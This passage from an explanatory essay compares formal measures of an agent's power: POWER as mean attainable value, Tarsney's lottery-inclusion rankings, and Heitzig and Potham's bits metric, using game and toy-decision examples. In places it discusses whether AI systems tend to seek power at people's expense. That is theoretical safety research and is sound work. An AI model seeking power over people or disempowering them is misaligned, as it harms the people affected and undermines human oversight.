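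Stavrianos's main result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number. A penalty kick is a simple example. The striker kicks left or right, and the keeper dives to one of the same two sides. If they choose different sides, the striker scores. Otherwise, the keeper saves the shot.

| Reward to striker, reward to keeper | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
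|---|---|---|
| Striker kicks left | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Striker kicks right | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The rewards add up to 1 in every cell. To find the striker's POWER, we hold the keeper's strategy fixed and find the best reply. If the keeper dives left 60% of the time, the best reply is to kick right, which scores 60% of the time, so the striker's POWER is 0.6.

| Striker kicks left | Keeper dives left | Chance of a goal | Striker's POWER | Keeper's POWER | Total POWER |
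|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 70% of the time | 60% of the time | 0.46 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 50% of the time | 60% of the time | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 50% of the time | 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Stavrianos proves that in a constant-sum game the players' POWER adds up to at least the constant. The sum equals the constant exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, which means that no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. This is because each player's best reply is worth at least as much as the strategy they actually play, and the strategies actually played are worth the constant in total. The two totals are equal only if everyone is already playing a best reply.

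A player's own POWER doesn't change when they play better. When the striker stops favouring the left, the striker's POWER stays at 0.6 and the keeper's falls from 0.7 to 0.5, because the keeper can no longer exploit the habit. Filan said on AXRP that this means "Everyone's really powerful as long as everyone's really bad at stuff", which he called weird.

Some of the strangeness comes from adding up the players' POWER, because the total isn't a quantity they could divide between them. Each player's POWER is calculated as if the other player carries on as before, so a total of 2 counts both a guaranteed goal and a guaranteed save from the same kick. Stavrianos gives the example of a chess game between two beginners, where either could win by playing optimally against the other's mistakes, but they couldn't both win.

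The rest of the strangeness comes from the lottery problem. The beginner has a high POWER because a winning series of moves exists, even though the beginner doesn't know what it is. A strategy in a Bayesian game gives a behaviour for each goal, as pol does. If we use each player's actual strategy as their pol, the players' POWER adds up to the constant however badly they play. For example, when both always choose left, the keeper has 1 and the striker has 0. So the extra POWER in Stavrianos's theorem measures only what the players lose by not playing their best replies.

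The theorem also covers fewer cases than it seems to. If the striker's goal could change while the keeper's stayed the same, their rewards would no longer add up to 1. So when the players' goals in a constant-sum game are independent of each other, each player has in effect only one goal, and there is nothing to average over. The guard example avoids this restriction only because the guard's goal changes whenever the agent's does.

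Stavrianos draws a general principle from the theorem, which he calls power-scarcity. It says that in games with several players, when one player gains POWER, others tend to lose it. The penalty kick example supports only part of this. Between the second and third rows of the table, the keeper loses 0.2 and nobody gains. POWER passes from one player to another only if the total stays fixed, as it does when the players are at an equilibrium both before and after the change and the constant is the same.

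At the opposite extreme, all players get the same reward. Stavrianos suspected that each player would then have as much POWER as if the others were following that player's instructions. This isn't true for every set of strategies. Suppose two friends want to meet, and meeting at the cinema is worth 1 to both, meeting at the café is worth 0.5, and missing each other is worth 0. If both always go to the café, they are at a Nash equilibrium, because neither can do better by going to the cinema alone. Each has a POWER of 0.5, but would have 1 if the other followed their instructions.

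Most situations lie between these extremes. Filan's example was someone who invents the computer and sells it, so that everyone can do more than before. He guessed that people first increase one another's power through inventions and vaccines, then fight over it once nobody can gain more without somebody else losing. Turner had no formal account of such cases. He expected the world to be fairly competitive already, because power is useful to nearly everyone and people will have taken most of the easy ways to get it. A follow-up project, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, proposed several numerical measures of how far players' interests agree, which might predict how scarce POWER is, but left their relation to POWER open.

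### Power to achieve and power over people

Thorstad objects that being well placed to achieve its goals does not by itself give an agent power over anyone. An agent might seek that position to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. He also cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might remove some of an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

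An example shows what POWER leaves out. Two neighbours, Ana and Ben, each have two places where they could settle for good. Each cares only about where they themselves settle, with uniform IID rewards, so each has a POWER of 2/3. Ana could build a bridge to a third place that both could use, or she could fence off one of Ben's places and keep it for herself.

| What Ana does | Ana's POWER | Ben's POWER |
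|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Builds the bridge | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Fences off one of Ben's places | 3/4 | 1/2 |

By the definition of a POWER-seeking action, Ana seeks exactly as much POWER with the bridge as with the fence. To conclude that she is a threat to Ben, we need a further premise about where her extra options come from. Turner and colleagues concede that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why seeking POWER tends to disempower other agents. Turner also told Filan that seeking power isn't bad in itself, though he expected most ways for an AI system to seek it would turn out badly for people.

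A defender of the definition could reply that it was never meant to measure only power over people. If Brey is right that "power over" is a special case of "power to", the total should already include control over others, and it does if the goals include what happens to other people. Suppose a jailer can settle in either of two places and can also decide whether a prisoner goes free or stays locked up for good. There are four possible outcomes, and if each has its own IID reward, the jailer's POWER is 4/5. Without the prisoner, it would be 2/3.

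A hermit who can settle in any of four places on an empty island has a POWER of 4/5, the same as the jailer. The jailer's POWER includes control over the prisoner, but the measure doesn't distinguish control over a person from control over physical surroundings.

We can separate the two by changing the reward distribution. If every goal concerns only whether the prisoner is free, with an independent uniform reward for each possibility, the jailer has a POWER of 2/3. The hermit, who can't affect the prisoner, has 1/2. POWER measured this way is quite close to what Brey means by power over someone. Someone has to decide which goals are about the prisoner, but every use of POWER requires a choice of goals.

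Even this version would count the ability to decide what a person has for breakfast, which is usually a trivial power over them. To find out whether one agent can disempower another, we also have to calculate the second agent's POWER and see how much the first agent's choices can change it. Ana can move Ben's POWER anywhere from 1/2 to 3/4, but her own POWER doesn't reflect this. These figures also don't show whether she will build the bridge or the fence, which matters most for the predictions about AI systems that Thorstad criticizes. A defender can reply that no measure of ability should show that, because Ana has this power over Ben as long as she could build the fence, even if she never does.

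## Other ways to combine abilities across goals

POWER combines any agent's abilities by averaging them over the goals. Other ways of combining them can rank the same positions differently.

Suppose state A is a place at a music academy and state B is a place at a general college. Three goals are equally likely: becoming a violinist, a nurse or a lawyer. The table gives the best chance of achieving each goal from each state.

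| State | Violinist | Nurse | Lawyer | Mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.533 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A has the higher mean, but B is better for two goals out of three and has the better worst case.

The mean is the overall chance of success for an applicant who will discover her vocation later, but other summaries suit other purposes.

The worst case is a suitable measure for someone who wants a guarantee and can't say how likely each goal is. But it can't distinguish between states if even one goal is unachievable from all of them. If we add the goal of walking on the moon tomorrow, both states have a worst case of 0. With uniform IID rewards, the worst case is 0 in every state because some possible goals give almost no reward anywhere.

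Counting the goals for which each state is better has one advantage over taking the mean, because the goals don't need a common unit. If we halve both values for the violinist goal, A's mean falls to 0.367 and B's to 0.417, so B now has the higher mean. B is still better for two of the three goals.

However, comparing states by counting the goals for which each is better can produce a cycle. Suppose state C attains 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 on three goals, D attains 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, and E attains 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. C is better than D for two goals, D is better than E for two, and E is better than C for two, so assigning a single number to each state could not reproduce these comparisons.

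### When seeking POWER is a detour

Optimality probability, the share of goals for which an action is optimal, is a count of this kind. If an agent must choose between A and B, going to A seeks more POWER, but going to B is optimal for two thirds of goals. Turner and colleagues say that optimality probability measures "median" optimal value, while POWER depends on the mean. This description is loose, because one state can be better than another for most goals and still have a lower median. For example, suppose one state attains 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3 on three goals, and another attains 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9. The first state is better for two of the three goals, but its median is 0.3 and the second state's is 0.5.

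In their own counterexample, the action that seeks more POWER is optimal for only a third of goals. The example uses uniform IID rewards and the limit as γ approaches 1. We can picture a traveller at a crossroads who can go north to a lodge, where she can stay for good, or north-east to a fork. Two paths lead from the fork, each to a cottage she can never leave. Another path leads from the lodge to the fork, so she can still reach both cottages from the lodge.

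From the lodge, the traveller can end up in the best of three places, so the lodge's POWER is 3/4. From the fork, she can end up in the best of two, so the fork's POWER is 2/3. Going north therefore seeks more POWER. But it is optimal only if she wants to stay at the lodge, which is the best of the three places for a third of goals. If she wants a cottage, she should go straight to the fork, because stopping at the lodge would only delay her.

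The mean is higher for the lodge because the gains from going there are large and the losses tiny. When the lodge is the best of the three places, its reward averages 3/4 and the better cottage's averages 1/2, so going north gains 1/4 on average. The lodge is best for 1/3 of goals, so the average gain over all goals is 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, which is the difference between 3/4 and 2/3. When a cottage is best, passing through the lodge delays arrival by one step, so the loss is at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99 and approaches 0 as γ approaches 1. Optimality probability depends only on how often gains and losses occur, not on their sizes.

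POWER is also calculated separately for each destination. The lodge's POWER includes the value of access to both cottages, even though the traveller could reach them from the crossroads without going to the lodge. If the northern path led instead to three cottages of its own, with no way across to the other two, going north would still lead to a POWER of 3/4, and it would now be optimal for three fifths of goals.

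The detour remains when we compare relabelings of the goals. Turner and colleagues prove that going north seeks at least as much POWER for most distributions, in their sense of "most", but it is not true that going north is at least as likely to be optimal for most distributions.

### Rankings that need no reward distribution

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney instead compares what an agent can bring about without putting a value on it. In his model, an agent makes a finite series of choices, with chance events along the way, and ends at one of several outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. The agent can also choose between strategies at random, so it can bring about any mixture of these lotteries. Utilities attach only to the final outcomes, so the model has no discount rate.

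Tarsney compares positions by their sets of available lotteries. Three of his definitions are:

- Inclusion: position s gives at least as much power as position t if every lottery available at t is also available at s.
- Interiority: s gives more power than t if all of t's lotteries lie strictly inside the set available at s, so that from any of them the agent at s could shift a little probability between outcomes in any direction.
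- Permuted inclusion: s gives at least as much power as t if, after we swap the labels of some outcomes throughout t's lotteries, all of them are available at s.

Suppose the possible outcomes are ending up in the left, middle or right room. Someone in a hall with doors to the left and right rooms can choose either, or toss a coin to decide. Someone locked in the left room can only end up there. The person in the hall can choose every lottery over outcomes that the prisoner can, and others too, so being in the hall gives more power by inclusion.

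To illustrate interiority, suppose a machine sends one person to one of three rooms at random, with probability 1/3 for each. A second person can name a room and get there with probability 0.8, with probability 0.1 of ending up in each of the others. By choosing at random which room to name, the second person can match the first person's odds and also shift them slightly towards any room. The hall doesn't have this relation to the locked left room, because nobody in either place can reach the middle room.

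If the prisoner is locked in the middle room instead, neither set of lotteries contains the other, so inclusion doesn't rank the two positions. Swapping the labels "left" and "middle" turns the prisoner's only lottery into one that the hall offers, so the hall gives more power by permuted inclusion. Permuted inclusion is close to the "for most" relation, which also involves finding a relabeled copy of one position's possibilities among another's.

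Inclusion and interiority don't need a reward distribution. If s includes t, no goal has a lower attainable value at s, so the mean attainable value is at least as high at s under every distribution. Conversely, Tarsney uses a theorem from geometry to prove that if t offers a lottery that s doesn't, some goal has a higher attainable value at t. Under a distribution containing only that goal, t has the higher mean. Inclusion therefore ranks s at least as high as t exactly when the mean is at least as high at s under every reward distribution.

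Several things people ordinarily count as sources of power fit these definitions, at least approximately. Tarsney points out that an agent that survives can usually produce the same lottery its destruction would have produced by doing nothing, so survival gives it more power by inclusion. Free information can't remove any lotteries, because the agent can ignore it. Money or energy might expand the set of available lotteries in every direction, though he says this takes more idealization.

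Inclusion can't rank the results of most choices, because most choices close off some possibilities and open others. It can't rank A and B in the first table, since A is better for the violinist goal and B is better for the other two. If we treat the three careers as three outcomes, permuted inclusion can't rank them either. A can make one outcome certain, which B can't do however the outcomes are relabeled, but B can give any chosen outcome a probability of 0.5, which A can't.

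Even where permuted inclusion applies, an action can have strictly more power without being more likely to be optimal. In an example of Tarsney's, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between the lotteries (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) over the same outcomes. If we swap outcomes 1 and 2, the lottery from going up becomes one of the two available below, so going down gives strictly more power. But going up is better whenever outcome 1 is worth more than outcome 2, and going down is better whenever it is worth less. If these two cases are equally likely, going down is no more likely to be optimal than going up. The extra option does raise the mean, which is 0.5 for going up and about 0.528 for going down when utilities are uniform and IID.

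### Why no such ranking is complete

Tarsney asks whether a better definition could rank every pair of positions. He requires that if we know almost nothing about an agent's goal, the agent should be more likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions, and equally likely to choose either if they tie. He keeps the earlier condition that a goal is as likely as any rearrangement of it, and also assumes that no assignment of utilities is ruled out and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He proves that no complete ranking can meet his requirement under every distribution over goals that fits these assumptions.

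The proof needs only one awkward pair of positions. Suppose a club draws lots for its holiday, with one slip for each of four resorts. Vera can remove one slip, which gives each of the other resorts a probability of 1/3. Xavier can add two slips for one resort, which gives it a probability of 3/6 and each of the others 1/6.

If a member likes three of the resorts and hates the fourth, Vera's position is better because she can remove the bad resort and be sure of a good one, while Xavier would get a good one with probability 5/6. If a member likes only one resort, Xavier's position is better because he can give it a probability of 1/2, while Vera can only give it 1/3. Tarsney calls the first kind of agent "easy to please" and the second "hard to please". The ranking of the fork and the turnstile reversed for a similar reason.

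Tarsney also considers a numerical measure that would rank every pair of agents. It takes every possible set of outcomes, finds the highest probability the agent can give to that set, and averages these probabilities. Vera and Xavier both get 31/48, about 0.646. This measure is itself an average optimal value, because averaging over all sets of outcomes is the same as averaging over goals that count each outcome as good or worthless with probability 1/2, independently of the rest. If we change that probability, Vera and Xavier get different numbers.

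| Chance that a given resort is good | Average attainable value for Vera (removes a slip) | Average attainable value for Xavier (adds two slips) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.981 | 0.933 |
| 0.5 | 0.646 | 0.646 |
| 0.1 | 0.133 | 0.181 |

The mean therefore gives a complete ranking, but it requires choosing a distribution. Two people who choose different distributions will agree wherever inclusion applies, but they may disagree about Vera and Xavier, and the rules of the draw won't settle which of them is right. Someone who refuses to choose a distribution avoids this disagreement but can't say whether Vera or Xavier has more power, or whether their power is equal.

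The choice matters less near the top of the scale. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. A position with absolute power includes every other position, so its mean is at least as high as theirs under every distribution. Several people can have absolute power at once. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza together are all so meek that any one of them could decide the toppings.

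### Counting goals in bits

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) keep a chosen set of goals but replace the mean. They want to design an AI system that increases people's power without guessing what anyone currently wants, so they need to measure how many goals a person could achieve.

In their framework, a goal is an event, represented as a set of states that the person might want to reach. No state in the set may be reachable from another, so that nobody can collect the reward twice. The value of a goal is then the probability that the event happens. This puts all goals on a common scale from 0 to 1, so assigning enormous rewards to one goal can't make it dominate the total.

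Heitzig and Potham calculate the probability for a person who acts partly from habit and partly by a rule that makes better actions more likely but not certain, rather than for one who follows an optimal policy. They also assume the person plans as if the machine might take the worst action it hasn't promised to avoid. This assumption gives the machine a reason to make promises, because a person who can rely on the machine can achieve more.

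If V(g) is the person's probability of achieving goal g, the power metric is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ, summed over all goals g

The designer chooses the exponent ζ (zeta), which is a positive number. If a person can achieve any of k goals for certain and has no chance of achieving the rest, the sum is k, whatever the exponent, and W is log₂ k. One sure goal gives 0 bits, two give 1 and eight give 3. Each doubling of k adds one bit, whereas the POWER of a hall with k locking doors cannot exceed 1. Under full rationality, bits add up across independent choices. Someone who can choose among four meals and, separately, among eight films can bring about 32 combinations, which gives 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

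Heitzig and Potham derive the sum from a few requirements. The measure shouldn't depend on the goals' labels, should change continuously, and should rise whenever the person gets better at any goal. Goals that a change doesn't affect shouldn't influence whether the change counts as an improvement. The worst case fails the third requirement, because A's worst case would still be 0.3 if its chance of producing a violinist fell from 1 to 0.9.

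The logarithm doesn't affect how one person's positions rank, and Heitzig and Potham call that choice somewhat arbitrary. The exponent can change the ranking. For the first table, ζ = 1 gives

- A: log₂(1 + 0.3 + 0.3) = log₂ 1.6 ≈ 0.678 bits
- B: log₂(0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.585 bits

With ζ = 1/2, each probability is replaced by its square root:

- A: log₂(1 + 0.548 + 0.548) ≈ 1.067 bits
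- B: log₂(0.707 + 0.707 + 0.707) ≈ 1.085 bits

At ζ = 1, the ranking is always the same as for the mean with equally likely goals, because the sum is the mean multiplied by the number of goals. Lower values of ζ favour a position that gives some chance of achieving many goals, and higher values favour one that makes a few goals nearly certain. B overtakes A when ζ is below about 0.64. At ζ = 2, A has 0.239 bits and B has −0.415.

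Heitzig and Potham choose an exponent above 1 because they want the machine to reduce uncertainty. They compare a person who can choose between two certain outcomes with a person who can choose between two coin tosses that together have four possible outcomes. The first person's sum is 2 for every exponent. The second's is 4 × (1/2)^ζ, which is 2 at ζ = 1 but 1 at ζ = 2, so the higher exponent gives the second person 0 bits instead of 1. They describe this as a form of risk aversion, but it applies only to the risk of failing at a given goal, not to the risk of having the wrong goal. An applicant who feared ending up with a vocation she couldn't pursue would prefer B, but an exponent of 2 penalizes B more than the mean does.

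The exponent also affects W for people with no choices. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, each a separate goal. If one outcome is certain whatever the person does, the sum is 1 and W is 0 bits. If a fair four-sided die decides the outcome, the sum at ζ = 2 is 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4 and W is −2 bits. Neither person can influence anything, so it is odd to say that one has less power, although the difference may still be useful in a machine meant to make people's lives more predictable. At ζ = 1 both have 0 bits, which at that exponent means having no control.

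As with POWER, W depends on how finely the modeller divides the world. If someone can reliably reach the coast or the mountains, and these are the only two goals, W is 1 bit. If the modeller replaces "the coast" with ten separate beaches that the person can also reliably reach, there are eleven goals and W is about 3.46 bits. Heitzig and Potham avoid treating every state as a goal partly because doing so would cause problems when somebody refines the model.

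### Is it trivial that power is useful?

All these measures make power useful almost by construction, and Gallow objects to such definitions in *Instrumental Divergence*. If power means being able to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, then power is worth having by definition, which he calls uninteresting. Birthday candles that could be had without giving anything up would never be a disadvantage either, but that is no reason to expect intelligent machines to collect them.

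Gallow also objects to defining power as having more options, a definition he attributes to Turner and colleagues among others. He doubts that power in this sense is always useful, because more options take longer to consider and having more options than one's neighbours can cause resentment. POWER leaves out the effort of deliberation because an optimal policy needs none, but it could account for the neighbours' resentment if the model included how they would react.

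Tarsney notes that Gallow's definition concerns an agent's own ends, while his own definitions don't. He then gives two replies to the charge of triviality. One is that his results, though elementary, imply that an agent will sometimes give something up or take risks to gain power. Suppose the person whom a machine sends to one of three rooms at random values the left room at 1 and the others at 0. They could instead take a gamble that leaves them in a worthless room for good with probability p, and otherwise lets them reach any room they name with probability 0.8. Refusing is worth 1/3 and the gamble is worth 0.8 × (1−p), so they should accept any risk below 7/12, or about 58%. Under interiority, every goal on which outcomes differ in value justifies some risk of this kind.

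Tarsney also replies that the general result covers survival, information and resources, which earlier writers had proposed one at a time as useful for almost any goal. This is a good reply to the claim that the result is uninteresting, but it depends on showing that these things expand the set of lotteries. That doesn't follow from the definition, and Tarsney admits that the argument for resources is an idealization.

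Gallow also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he doesn't intend to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, the traveller at the crossroads shouldn't go to the lodge for most goals, even though it has more POWER than the fork. Turner and colleagues use that example to argue that optimal policies don't seek POWER by definition.

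Gallow's charge of triviality is correct about one claim involving POWER. By definition, if an agent will receive a goal at random from the reward distribution, a position with more POWER gives it a higher expected reward from the next step onwards. But finding out which positions have more POWER takes calculation. Suppose there are 100 equally likely goals. A box of candles raises the chance of achieving one of them by 0.1, and a sum of money raises the chance of achieving each of 80 of them by 0.1. Neither lowers the chance of achieving any goal, so both are useful in the sense that Gallow finds trivial, but the candles raise the average chance of success by 0.001 and the money raises it by 0.08.
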